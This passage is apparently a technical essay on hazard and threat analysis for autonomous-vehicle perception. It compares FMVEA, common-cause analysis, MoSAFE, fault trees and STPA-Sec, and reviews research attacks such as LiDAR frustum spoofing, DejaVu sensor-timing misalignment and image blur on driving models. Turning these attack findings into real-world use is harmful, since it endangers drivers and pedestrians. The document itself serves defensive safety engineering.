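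*What Would Trojans Do?* (Hallyburton, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) assumes that an attacker has compromised one sensor from the inside, for instance through its supply chain, but cannot see the rest of the vehicle's data. In tests with Apollo and recorded driving data, attacks on the camera alone had little effect on safety, while LiDAR attacks could cause emergency braking or collisions. A team could reasonably use this evidence to lower the severity of many camera rows in the FMVEA, at least for systems that rely on LiDAR as heavily as those tested.

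### One cause that misleads both sensors

Strong light was the fault that Tian and colleagues reproduced most reliably on the real vehicle, in 92 percent of cases on average. It overexposes the camera image and also reduces the LiDAR's range and point density, so neither sensor can compensate for what the other has lost.

An attacker can aim for the same result with a physical object. Khan and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Zhu and colleagues in which objects interfered with camera, LiDAR and radar together. Tian and colleagues describe earlier work by Cao and colleagues, who designed objects that a driving system failed to detect with either camera or LiDAR, which led to crashes. Zhu's and Cao's groups both used simulations with Apollo and assumed that the attacker knew the perception models in detail. That knowledge is hard for someone at the roadside to get, though it might come from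 open-source software or a leaked model.

Researchers have studied few attacks of this kind. In their April 2026 review of 48 studies, Khan and colleagues distinguish 20 attack methods by the medium, the module under attack and the physical principle. Only seven of the studies attack systems that fuse sensors, and two of those concern how a vehicle works out its own position, not how it detects objects. Three of the seven manipulate only one sensor. Khan and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the need to synchronise two sets of equipment when attacking two sensors, and partly to a belief that redundancy makes fusion secure. Sixteen of the papers propose a defence based on fusion, often without evidence that it would stop the attack in question. The same assumption that fusion protects the system lowers the severity ratings in a component table.

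Khan and colleagues simulated an attack that combines an infrared projection for the camera with false LiDAR points. They inserted a picture of a pedestrian into a recorded street scene and added a matching cluster of LiDAR points. The software reported a pedestrian with a confidence of 0.74, higher than the 0.43 for a real car in the same scene.

The experiment supports much less than the paper claims. The researchers gave the software the data that a successful attack would produce, so they tested neither the projection nor the LiDAR signals. The software found a pedestrian, but this was expected because the inserted data came from, or closely resembled, real pedestrians. The researchers acknowledge that haze, sunlight, the camera's infrared filter and the timing of the LiDAR pulses could all weaken a real attack. They show only one scene and give no success rate.

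The experiment also may not have tested fusion. Khan and colleagues call the model a fusion model, but it is PointPillars, which they describe elsewhere in their paper as software for LiDAR data and which Hallyburton and colleagues list as LiDAR-only. If the researchers used the standard version, the inserted picture did not affect the result.

### False points in line with a real car

An attacker may not need to mislead the camera if a false LiDAR reading can be made consistent with the camera's correct image. Hallyburton and colleagues demonstrated this in 2021. Their attacker can send false signals to the LiDAR from outside the vehicle, but has no access to the camera or the vehicle's software and does not know which perception model the vehicle uses.

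The first attack tested placed false LiDAR points without regard to the camera. It generally succeeded less than 5 percent of the time against three of the four fusion models in this test, because the camera data corrected the LiDAR error. The fourth model, EPNET, was more vulnerable, possibly because nearly 40 percent of its detections were false even without an attack.

The second attack, called a frustum attack, exploits a single camera's inability to measure distance. A box in a camera image could contain a small object nearby or a large one far away, so the object could be anywhere in a pyramid-shaped region in front of the camera, called a frustum. The attacker places false LiDAR points inside a real car's frustum, so they appear to match the camera image.

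This can work because the overlap test that matches boxes in late fusion compares their outlines in the picture and does not check distance. Suppose the real car is 20 metres away and the false one is the same size but 25 metres away. In the picture, the false car is 20/25 = 0.8 times as wide and as high, so its outline has 0.64 times the area. If the smaller outline lies inside the larger one, the IoU is 0.64. This exceeds the threshold of 0.5, so the software, working as designed, accepts a distance that is five metres wrong.

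Hallyburton and colleagues simulated more than 75 million variations of the attack on KITTI recordings, using seven perception models, four of which fuse camera and LiDAR. They could create a false object in nearly 100 percent of cases for cars between 15 and 60 metres away, although the rate dipped for one model beyond 40 metres. They could also make about half of the cars at 35 metres disappear, except with EPNET.

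The researchers counted a car as "attackable" if at least one of the many settings they tried worked, so these percentages are not success rates for a single attempt. If each of 500 independent settings had only a 1 percent chance of working, at least one would work more than 99 percent of the time. An attacker on the road cannot try them all on the same scene, and so would succeed less often. The results still show that very different models share the weakness.

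Some models assign exactly one position to each car that the camera finds. In these models, a false object replaces the real one, so the car appears to have moved. The researchers call this a translation. In one example, the model placed the car at the false LiDAR points even though the real car had more than ten times as many. A planner might brake for a car that seems too close, or fail to brake for one that seems too far away.

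The physical evidence is more limited. The researchers used real equipment to place false points at different distances behind a car, but they did not fully demonstrate the attack with both the attacker's device and the target car moving. They also report that sustained attacks misled Apollo's tracking and control in simulator case studies.

The same threat mode on the same component can have two very different effects, which is the main difficulty for the failure table. False LiDAR points at a random position will usually contradict the camera, which may justify a low severity. False points in line with a real car can have a high severity. A random fault would seldom produce this alignment, but an attacker can choose it. The table therefore needs two rows for false LiDAR points, and the second has to mention what the camera detects.

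Hallyburton and colleagues (2023) propose two defences. One monitors how often the sensors disagree, and it reduced the success rate of attacks that create false objects to below 20 percent. The other tracks LiDAR and camera detections separately and then combines the tracks, which reduced safety-critical incidents to below 5 percent across the attacks tested. Comparing tracks lets the software check detections over time instead of relying on agreement in a single frame.

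### Correct data from different moments

Fusion can also fail when neither sensor's data contain a false object. In *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2025), Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues describe DejaVu, an attack that makes the software combine a current reading from one sensor with an older reading from another, both genuine. The attacker needs considerable knowledge of the system and access to the vehicle's internal network, which is much harder to get than access to a road sign.

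The researchers delayed recorded camera and LiDAR data by up to five frames and measured the effect on two detection models and one tracking model. The table shows the scores for cars, all out of 100. The detection scores are average precision. The tracking score falls when the tracker misses cars, reports cars that aren't there or mistakes one car for another.

| Model and delay | No delay | Camera delayed | LiDAR delayed | Both delayed equally |
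|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVXNet, detection, one frame | 84.1 | 84.1 | 9.7 | 9.7 |
| BEVFusion, detection, one frame | 88.8 | 82.2 | 30.5 | 9.6 |
| MMF-JDT, tracking, three frames | 82.1 | 22.1 | 81.3 | 81.3 |

The effect of a camera delay depends on whether the LiDAR data are late too, so a team could not have predicted the last column, where both are delayed, from the two before it. With BEVFusion, the separate delays lower the score by 6.6 and 58.3 points, which add up to 64.9, but delaying both lowers it by 79.2. With the tracking model, delaying the camera alone lowers the score by 60 points, and delaying the LiDAR by the same amount of time restores almost all of them.

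The scores do not directly measure danger on the road. KITTI's LiDAR records about ten frames per second, so a vehicle travelling at 30 miles per hour gets about 1.3 metres closer to a parked car between frames. If the parked car is 4 metres long, its old and new outlines on the ground have an IoU of about 0.5. The 70 percent overlap test from the camera study would count this as a complete miss, although the planner would still receive a detection of the car. Some of the drop from 84.1 to 9.7 may therefore reflect cars detected in slightly the wrong place. The tracking score of 81.3, by contrast, understates the danger, because the vehicle would be acting on a scene that is three frames old and, at the same speed and frame rate, would have travelled about 4 metres since then.

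Shahriar and colleagues also tested the attack on a small bench network, where it made the software pair mismatched camera and LiDAR recordings. In a simulator, they attacked Autoware by resending old LiDAR data. In one case the car failed to notice an oncoming truck and hit it head-on. In another it braked for a vehicle that had already passed. The delay can therefore affect braking, but the paper does not report how often this happens, and the researchers did not test the attack on a real vehicle.

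STRIDE fits this attack better than it fit the attack with tape on a sign. Changing a message's timestamp is ordinary tampering, and signing the timestamps is a sensible countermeasure. A clock that drifts by accident can have the same effect, so the fault and the attack could share a failure mode, as FMVEA is designed to allow. The effect columns are harder to fill in, because a delay matters only relative to the other sensor.

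### From 36 rows to 540

The obvious response is to add rows for combinations. Suppose a perception system has six components, such as the camera, the LiDAR, their two detectors, the fusion software and the tracker. If the team considers all six STRIDE threats for each one, it has 6 × 6 = 36 single rows. There are 15 ways to choose two different components, and each choice allows 6 × 6 = 36 combinations of threats:

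15 × 36 = 540 pairs

At ten minutes a row, the single threats take six hours and the pairs take another 90. Combinations of three components would add 4,320 rows and 720 hours. The team would also have to consider the order and timing of the two attacks in each pair, which the row count does not include.

Even the 540 pairs would not include the frustum attack, because it affects only one component. The attack is dangerous because it combines a false LiDAR reading with a correct camera reading, so to include it the team would have to add "works normally" as a seventh state for each component. The same is true of DejaVu when only one stream is late. The list would include an object that misleads both sensors only if someone had added altered inputs to the STRIDE categories.

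Tian and colleagues faced the same problem with faults, because their 16 camera faults and eight LiDAR faults could form 128 pairs. They considered simultaneous faults rare in real traffic, so they kept only pairs with the same environmental cause, such as bumpy roads, sleet or strong light. This makes the work manageable and is sound for faults that are independent. If each sensor has a 1 percent chance of missing a pedestrian and the misses are independent, both sensors will miss in one case in 10,000.

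A shared cause makes joint misses much more likely. Suppose one in ten of each sensor's misses comes from strong light that blinds both. The probability of a joint miss from this cause is 0.001. The remaining misses, with a probability of 0.009 for each sensor, coincide by chance with a probability of about 0.00008. The total is roughly 0.0011, about 11 times higher than for independent misses, although neither sensor is less reliable than before.

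An attacker who targets both sensors is also a shared cause, even when using a different technique on each. Suppose attacks on the camera and attacks on the LiDAR each occur on one drive in 10,000. Both would occur on the same drive once in 100 million drives if the attackers were unrelated, but once in 10,000 if the same person always attacked both sensors. Either technique may still fail, but the team cannot treat the two attempts as independent.

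### A common-cause analysis and a row for fusion

Safety engineers can look for shared causes with a common-cause analysis. The team starts from conditions that several components share, such as location, power supply, clock, software or supplier, rather than from a single component. For each condition, it asks which components would fail together and whether the rest could still do the job. The analysis has one entry per cause instead of one per combination of components. An entry for "strong light from ahead" would name both the camera and the LiDAR, so the team could no longer treat either as a backup for the other. To include attacks, the team could add objects on the road and people with access to several components to the list of conditions.

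The other option is to give the fusion function one or more rows of its own that describe what can be wrong with the combined scene. Molloy and McDermid's prompts would work here: an object is missing, an object does not exist, or an object has the wrong position. The team would also add "data from different moments combined" as a failure mode.

| Problem | Common-cause analysis | Possible row for the fusion function |
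|---|---|---|
| Strong light | Covers both sensors in one entry | Real object missing |
| One object that misleads both sensors | Covers it if the team includes objects on the road | Real object missing, or false object present |
| False LiDAR points in line with a real car | Probably misses it, since only the LiDAR is affected | Object at the wrong distance |
| Camera and LiDAR out of step | Finds an error in a shared clock, but may miss a delay in one stream | Data from different moments combined |

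A common-cause analysis covers only the causes the team lists, and the team may not think of an object that nobody has built yet. The analysis also shows which components a cause can affect, but not how the fusion software will respond. In the DejaVu results, for example, a delay common to both streams was the worst case for BEVFusion but did almost no harm to the tracking score. The team would need to test the actual model before rating the entry.

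A row for the fusion function covers all four problems in the table because it starts from a wrong result, whether or not a component is broken. The row is less helpful for causes and likelihood. "Object at the wrong distance" could come from a misaligned LiDAR, false points or a late signal, which need different countermeasures and occurrence ratings, so the team would have to link the row to entries for each cause. The team also has to set the detection rating carefully. A check for disagreement between the sensors may catch most accidental errors, but an attacker who places false points in line with a real car does so because they pass that check.

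The fusion row is easiest to use with late fusion, where engineers can inspect the camera box, the LiDAR box and the rule that joined them. With early fusion, they can see that the combined scene is wrong but have no separate results to compare, so they may need to run extra single-sensor detectors for monitoring. Either way, the row describes only the scene that the planner receives, not the effect on driving. Placing a car ten metres too far away could cause a crash if the car is directly ahead, but may make no difference if it is parked on the other side of the road.

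## Speed control: working back from dangerous vehicle behaviour

Reporting a car in the wrong position is dangerous only in some driving situations, so a team that starts from perception errors has to work out the effect of each one on the road. The team can also start from dangerous driving and work back to what perception must have reported to cause it. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) does this for a function that controls a car's speed. STEAM is a model of how errors lead to harm, and MoSAFE is a method for applying it to a particular vehicle.

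Both build on ISO 21448, the standard for unsafe behaviour that occurs without a fault. The standard traces dangerous behaviour back to component errors but provides no way to describe which patterns of errors over time are dangerous. STEAM therefore treats such a pattern, called an error sequence, as the cause. One missed detection may delay braking briefly, and the car can make up for this by braking harder, but a long series of misses may leave too little room to do so.

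### Two seconds without brakes

In the worked example, a car travels at 15 metres per second (about 34 miles per hour) towards a vehicle standing 117.5 metres ahead. The planner wants to stop 5 metres behind it and keeps recalculating the braking this requires:

required braking = v² / (2 × (d − 5))

Here v is the car's speed and d is its distance from the vehicle. At the start, the result is 15² / (2 × 112.5) = 1 metre per second squared, which is gentle, since the car can brake at up to 8 metres per second squared.

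The team uses HAZOP guidewords to list how the actual braking could differ from this. The car might fail to brake, brake too little or brake too hard. Czarnecki and Kuwajima focus on interruptions, in which the car stops braking and speeds up again at 1 metre per second squared until it returns to 15 metres per second.

The length of interruption needed to cause a collision depends on when it happens. According to their equations, a car that fails to brake from the start of the approach can continue for almost 6.9 seconds and still avoid a collision by then braking fully. The worst moment comes much later, when the car has slowed to about 2.5 metres per second and is about 8 metres from the other vehicle. An interruption of 1.97 seconds is then enough for the two to touch.

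Several interruptions do less harm than one well-timed interruption of the same total length. In one example, two interruptions totalling 4 seconds lead to an impact at 6 metres per second, but a single interruption of 2.39 seconds can cause the same impact speed. Czarnecki and Kuwajima state this as a general theorem, without giving the proof. The theorem simplifies the analysis because the team only has to limit the total time without braking and can ignore how the interruptions are distributed.

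### From the brakes back to the detector

MoSAFE next uses weakest preconditions to find out what the planner must have received. A weakest precondition is the broadest condition on a component's input that produces a given output. For example, if an alarm rings when the temperature rises above 60 degrees or someone presses a button, the weakest precondition for ringing is "above 60 degrees or button pressed". "Above 60 degrees" is also enough to make it ring, but it leaves out the button. A safety analysis needs the weakest precondition because it includes every way to produce the output.

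When the tracker reports no vehicle, the planner receives the sensor's maximum range as the distance. If that range is 200 metres and the car is travelling at 10 metres per second, the required braking is 10² / (2 × 195), or about 0.26. The planner brakes only when the result is at least 1, so each time step in which the tracker misses the vehicle is a time step without braking. The model assumes that the speed and all reported distances are correct, so nothing else can interrupt the braking. With steps of a tenth of a second, 1.97 seconds rounds down to 19 steps, and the whole approach takes at most 150. The weakest precondition for a dangerous interruption is therefore that the tracker misses the vehicle in at least 19 of 150 steps.

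The tracker is harder to analyse because it bridges short gaps in the detections, so 19 misses by the detector might have an effect if they are consecutive but not if they are isolated. Czarnecki and Kuwajima approximate the set of dangerous sequences cautiously rather than describing each one exactly. They reason that the tracker can remove misses but never add any, so the detector must also have missed the vehicle at least 19 times. The resulting set includes many harmless sequences but should not leave out any dangerous ones.

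The derivation stops at the detector because nobody can work backwards through a neural network to describe all the pictures that would cause 19 misses. Instead, the team runs the detector on test data and measures how often this pattern of misses occurs in different conditions, such as fog or an unusual type of vehicle.

### Checking the limit in a simulator

Czarnecki and Kuwajima compared their model with a complete driving system in a detailed simulator. They removed the stationary vehicle from the detector's output for several consecutive frames, at the worst moment according to the model. After they adjusted the model to this car, it predicted that up to 16 missed frames would be safe, because the car itself could tolerate 7 and the tracker would bridge another 9.

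In 100 simulated runs with 23 missed frames each, the car never collided. With 24, it collided in 17 percent of runs, and with 27 it collided every time. The model was too cautious mainly because it assumed that the car would accelerate as hard as it could during the interruption. The 500 runs took 7.5 hours on one desktop computer, and the researchers estimate that a search without the model would probably have needed orders of magnitude more.

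They conclude that a developer can limit the risk of a collision by limiting how often the detector misses the vehicle in 24 or more of the 56 frames in an undisturbed approach. This conclusion relies heavily on the simulation. A hundred runs with 23 missed frames produced no collisions, but the true collision rate could still be about 3 percent, so the model's lower limit of 16 frames would be a safer choice for a requirement.

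The shortcut for the tracker is also incomplete, because the model includes a rule for dropping a vehicle but none for accepting one. If the tracker needed four consecutive detections before accepting a vehicle, it would never report the vehicle to the planner under the earlier pattern of three detections and one miss. It would thus add misses to the detector's 14 in 56 frames. The team could add the rule to the model and derive the limit again, but only if somebody notices that it is missing.

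### When someone chooses the sequence

Czarnecki and Kuwajima designed MoSAFE for unintended errors, but part of the result still holds when the errors are deliberate. If the model is correct, fewer than 19 missed frames cannot cause a collision, whether fog or an attacker caused them.

The likelihoods do change. If the detector misses 5 percent of frames, independently of one another, it will miss 19 or more out of 150 in about one approach in 5,000. That figure covers only accidental misses, so an attack still needs its own rating.

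The method counts every sequence of 19 or more misses as a possible collision, regardless of when it occurs. This overstates the danger from accidental errors, most of which come at a harmless moment, but it may be realistic for an attack. The attacker may not need to time the misses, because if the detector misses an altered vehicle only at close range, they would occur near the worst moment anyway.

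Czarnecki and Kuwajima also argue that a team does not need to know what in a picture caused the misses, as long as the pattern is rare enough in each set of conditions. This is sensible for accidents, whose exact cause may be impossible to find. It is less convincing for attacks, because an FMVEA requires a threat mode, and a team that doesn't know which alterations work will struggle to choose a countermeasure.

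The limit of 19 applies only to missing vehicles, so errors of position need their own analysis. The car plans to stop five metres behind the stationary vehicle. If a fusion attack made that vehicle appear ten metres too far away for the whole approach, the car would aim for a point five metres beyond the vehicle's real rear and, still braking gently, hit it at about 3 metres per second. A proportional error can be less harmful. When Czarnecki and Kuwajima halved the required braking throughout the approach, the car overshot its stopping point by less than two metres, so with the five-metre gap it would still stop before reaching the vehicle.

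### Rows that already contain a driving effect

An analyst can enter the derived limits directly in the detector's part of a component table. The durations and impact speeds below come from Czarnecki and Kuwajima, who use the ISO 26262 severity classes, from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening injuries).

| Failure or threat mode: stationary vehicle missed in | Time without braking | Worst vehicle-level effect | Severity |
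|---|---|---|---|
| 1–18 of 150 frames | Less than 1.97 s | No collision | None |
| 19–22 frames | 1.97–2.29 s | Collision at up to 5.3 m/s | S0 |
| 23–27 frames | 2.29–2.76 s | Collision at up to 7.8 m/s | S1 |
| 28–35 frames | 2.76–3.57 s | Collision at up to 10.3 m/s | S2 |
| 36 or more frames | More than 3.57 s | Collision at up to 15 m/s | S3 |

The severity column is deliberately cautious. It assumes that the car's own speed changes by the full impact speed, which is about right for hitting a heavy truck but about double the actual change for hitting a car of the same weight.

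In an FMVEA, each mode could have one row for fog and another for an altered input on the back of the stationary vehicle. The number of misses was a guess in the example of consecutive misses, but it no longer has to be, because the planner and tracker determine it.

These numbers apply to only one situation. If a wet road halved the maximum braking to 4 metres per second squared, the shortest dangerous interruption would be about 1.73 seconds, or 17 frames, by the same equations. A different approach speed or tracker setting would also change the numbers. Czarnecki and Kuwajima have applied the method to six scenarios, including a slower vehicle merging in front and a failure to yield at a junction, but they leave steering errors to later work. A practical table would probably list the lowest limit for each scenario and reference the model used to calculate it.

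### From a crash rate to a detector requirement

A carmaker also has to show that the rows together establish that the vehicle is safe. It usually does this in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. Salay and colleagues observe that such arguments tend not to link the performance of components to the safety of the vehicle. One published template includes a claim that the vehicle has at most 89 crashes per million miles and another that its detector identifies traffic lights correctly in 87 percent of images. The template does not show how the detector's performance contributes to the crash rate.

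ISCaP (Integration Safety Case for Perception) is their template for the missing part. Its top claim is that crashes caused by one perception component's errors stay below a set limit, assuming every other component works as designed. The argument then divides this limit among dangerous situations, such as when a car waiting to turn left fails to detect an oncoming vehicle. For each situation, the developer has to limit how often it arises, how often each dangerous error pattern occurs in it, and how often that pattern leads to a crash. The template also includes a claim that the listed patterns cover all the dangerous perception errors in that situation.

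MoSAFE can supply the patterns. For the stationary vehicle, the calculation is:

crashes per km = approaches per km × P(pattern in an approach) × P(crash if the pattern occurs)

Suppose the limit is one crash per 100 million kilometres and a car approaches a stationary vehicle once every 10 kilometres. If the team cautiously sets the last probability to 1, the pattern may occur in at most one approach in 10 million. To demonstrate this with 95 percent confidence from road tests alone, the team would need about 30 million approaches, or 300 million kilometres of driving, without the pattern occurring.

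An FMVEA table could support the claim that the patterns are complete, because it would show that the team had looked for deliberate causes as well as accidental ones. It could also test the assumption that everything else works as designed. For example, a row for delayed sensor data would describe an attack that violates this assumption even though the detector works perfectly. The table could not support the limits on how often events occur, because FMVEA scores only rank attacks.

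### Fault trees that include attacks

The simulated car offers a good example for the combined fault and attack trees that the 2014 FMVEA paper suggests. Its tracker bridges nine missed frames. An attacker who reduced this tolerance to zero would lower the predicted safe limit from 16 frames to 7. A tree with "car hits a stationary vehicle" at the top would then contain combinations such as these:

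| Combination | Kind |
|---|---|
| Fog hides the vehicle for 17 or more frames | Fault |
| An altered input hides the vehicle for 17 or more frames | Attack |
| Someone steals a maintenance login and removes the tracker's tolerance, and fog then hides the vehicle for 8 to 16 frames | Attack and fault |

Each part of the last combination could easily be rated minor in a component table, because the stolen login breaks nothing, the changed setting has no effect while the detector works well, and the tracker would normally bridge most of the gap caused by the fog. The tree joins the three parts with an AND gate.

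Ordinary fault trees use single events, such as "vehicle missed", which don't distinguish 7 missed frames from 17. Czarnecki and Kuwajima instead use error patterns as events. They also show how to handle two faulty inputs, for instance when the tracker misses the vehicle and the car underestimates its own speed. They add the two probabilities and ignore the case in which both errors occur, because the errors are independent and rare in their system. This approximation is unsafe if one attacker can cause both errors.

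According to VDA, fault trees have other limits in software. Each tree covers only one unwanted event, the method does not rank risks, and reliable failure probabilities usually do not exist. A team would still need a table or similar list to decide which trees to draw.

### Unsafe commands instead of broken parts

STPA-Sec, the security version of STPA (system-theoretic process analysis), also works from the top down, but it focuses on commands. STPA treats an accident as a failure of control. VDA describes it in four steps: the team decides which losses to prevent, draws the system as controllers with their commands and feedback, looks for commands that would be unsafe, and writes a safety requirement for each. Four prompts help the team find unsafe commands, and the examples below apply them to the speed-control function.

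| Prompt | Unsafe braking command |
|---|---|
| Necessary but not given | No braking for a stationary vehicle |
| Given incorrectly | Braking starts too late |
| Given but unnecessary | Emergency stop for a vehicle that does not exist |
| Given under the wrong conditions | Hard braking on ice |

STPA-Sec adds deliberate interference to the possible causes. If the planner gave no braking command, the team asks what feedback the planner had received and who could have influenced that feedback. The analysis can easily include an altered sign or vehicle because it does not require a component to fail or anyone to break into the car. It does not show how many missed frames would make the missing command dangerous, so a MoSAFE calculation would be a useful addition.

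Several of VDA's criticisms of STPA also apply to STPA-Sec, since both use the same model of commands and feedback. The team needs a detailed understanding of the system before it can draw the model. The team also has to work out the countermeasures itself, and the documentation takes much longer than with older methods. STPA produces no risk numbers, so a team that wants them has to do an FMEA as well.

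The evidence on effort is mixed:

| Method | Starting point | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| FMVEA | Component | Lowest of three methods in the study of a model boat |
| MoSAFE | Dangerous vehicle behaviour | Building and calibrating the models, plus 7.5 hours of computing for one scenario |
| Fault tree | One unwanted event | High, even for simple systems, according to VDA; attacks add further branches |
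| STPA-Sec | Unsafe command | Almost twice that of FMVEA in the boat study; VDA rates plain STPA as medium to high |

The boat study applied FMVEA to only one component, and VDA describes an ordinary FMEA of software as a lot of work. A carmaker should therefore not choose a component table just to save time.

### What the German handbook recommends

VDA's November 2025 handbook covers fault trees and STPA but not STPA-Sec or FMVEA. A carmaker can still use either method because the handbook is a non-binding recommendation, but it would have to explain the choice to suppliers and auditors without the handbook's support.

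VDA writes that even the latest version of FMEA has methodological limitations for evaluating software risks, and often advises combining methods to suit the phase of development. It suggests supplementing FMEA, the work on ISO 21448 and the cybersecurity analysis with the results of STPA. A team that followed this advice could start from an unsafe braking command and end with rows in a component table, much as with MoSAFE. The team would still have separate tables for failures and attacks, and would have to link them itself.

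The handbook also includes event trees, which trace an error forwards to its possible outcomes. An event tree for a misread speed limit could branch on whether the map check rejects the reading and, if not, whether the planner detects the sudden jump. If the map check misses 10 percent of such errors and the planner misses half of those, 5 percent reach the brakes and accelerator. An attacker might raise this to 50 percent by choosing a road with no speed limit in the map, so the team would need separate figures for attacks here as well.

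### Driving systems with no separate detector

All of these analyses are harder when a single trained model does everything from processing sensor data to making driving decisions. The parts of such a model exchange long lists of numbers that people can't interpret, so a team cannot specify that a certain signal must not be wrong for more than 19 frames. Czarnecki and Kuwajima acknowledge that their backward derivation does not work for systems made mostly of neural networks. The vehicle-level half of MoSAFE still works, because 1.97 seconds without braking is equally dangerous whatever software caused it.

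*AD²*, a study from February 2026, tested two driving models of this type, Transfuser and Interfuser, on a 1,130-metre route through heavy traffic in the CARLA simulator. Its three attacks altered the camera pictures but not the data from the other sensors. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each violation, such as 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. The table shows the scores for two of the attacks, one that blurred the pictures and one that added coloured stripes.

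| Attack | Transfuser | Interfuser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 74.24 |
| Blur in every frame | 0.13 | 1.47 |
| Blur in every fourth frame | 18 | 26.13 |
| Blur in every eleventh frame | 36 | 70 |
| Severe stripes in every frame | 0.26 | 60 |
| Severe stripes in every fourth frame | 100 | 12.6 |

Blurring one frame in eleven reduced Transfuser's score to 36, which corresponds to two collisions with other vehicles (100 × 0.6 × 0.6). In the speed-control example, the same attack would affect about 14 of 150 frames. Even if the detector missed the stationary vehicle in all of them, the number of misses would be below the limit of 19. The two systems and situations are very different, but the result suggests that scattered errors can be harmful in a model without a separate tracker.

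The results for the stripes are erratic. Transfuser had a perfect score with severe stripes in every fourth frame but barely moved when they were in every frame. Interfuser sometimes scored higher under attack than without one, partly because it drove so cautiously in the undisturbed run that it ran out of time. The scores appear to come from one run per setting on a single route, so chance may explain some of these differences. The results show that severe failures can happen, but there are too few runs to support a likelihood rating.

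A driving score is also a poor way to record the vehicle-level effect. Transfuser's two lowest scores, 0.13 and 0.26, look almost the same, but the car behaved very differently in the two cases. With continuous blur, it completed 65 percent of the route and committed many violations. With continuous stripes, it committed none but got only about three metres from the start. A failure table should list the blur case as repeated collisions and the stripes case as a stranded car.

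A team can still draw up a short table for such a vehicle, with rows for each sensor, the driving model as a whole and any separate safety functions. Interfuser has a safety controller that restricts its driving decisions, and the researchers credit this controller for Interfuser's smaller losses. They also built a separate attack detector that compares pictures from three cameras and two successive moments. It recognized every attack in their test, but they had trained it on the same three types of attack, so the perfect result is little evidence of how it would handle a new type. In the table, the detector's failure mode would be "attack not recognized".

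To fill in the row for the driving model, the team has to test the complete system. Czarnecki and Kuwajima describe automated searches in a simulator for inputs that make a vehicle behave dangerously. An attacker also looks for such inputs, so these searches suit threat modes better than counting errors on ordinary test drives does. The team can enter any collision found in the table as a vehicle-level effect, but finding none does not prove that the vehicle is safe.
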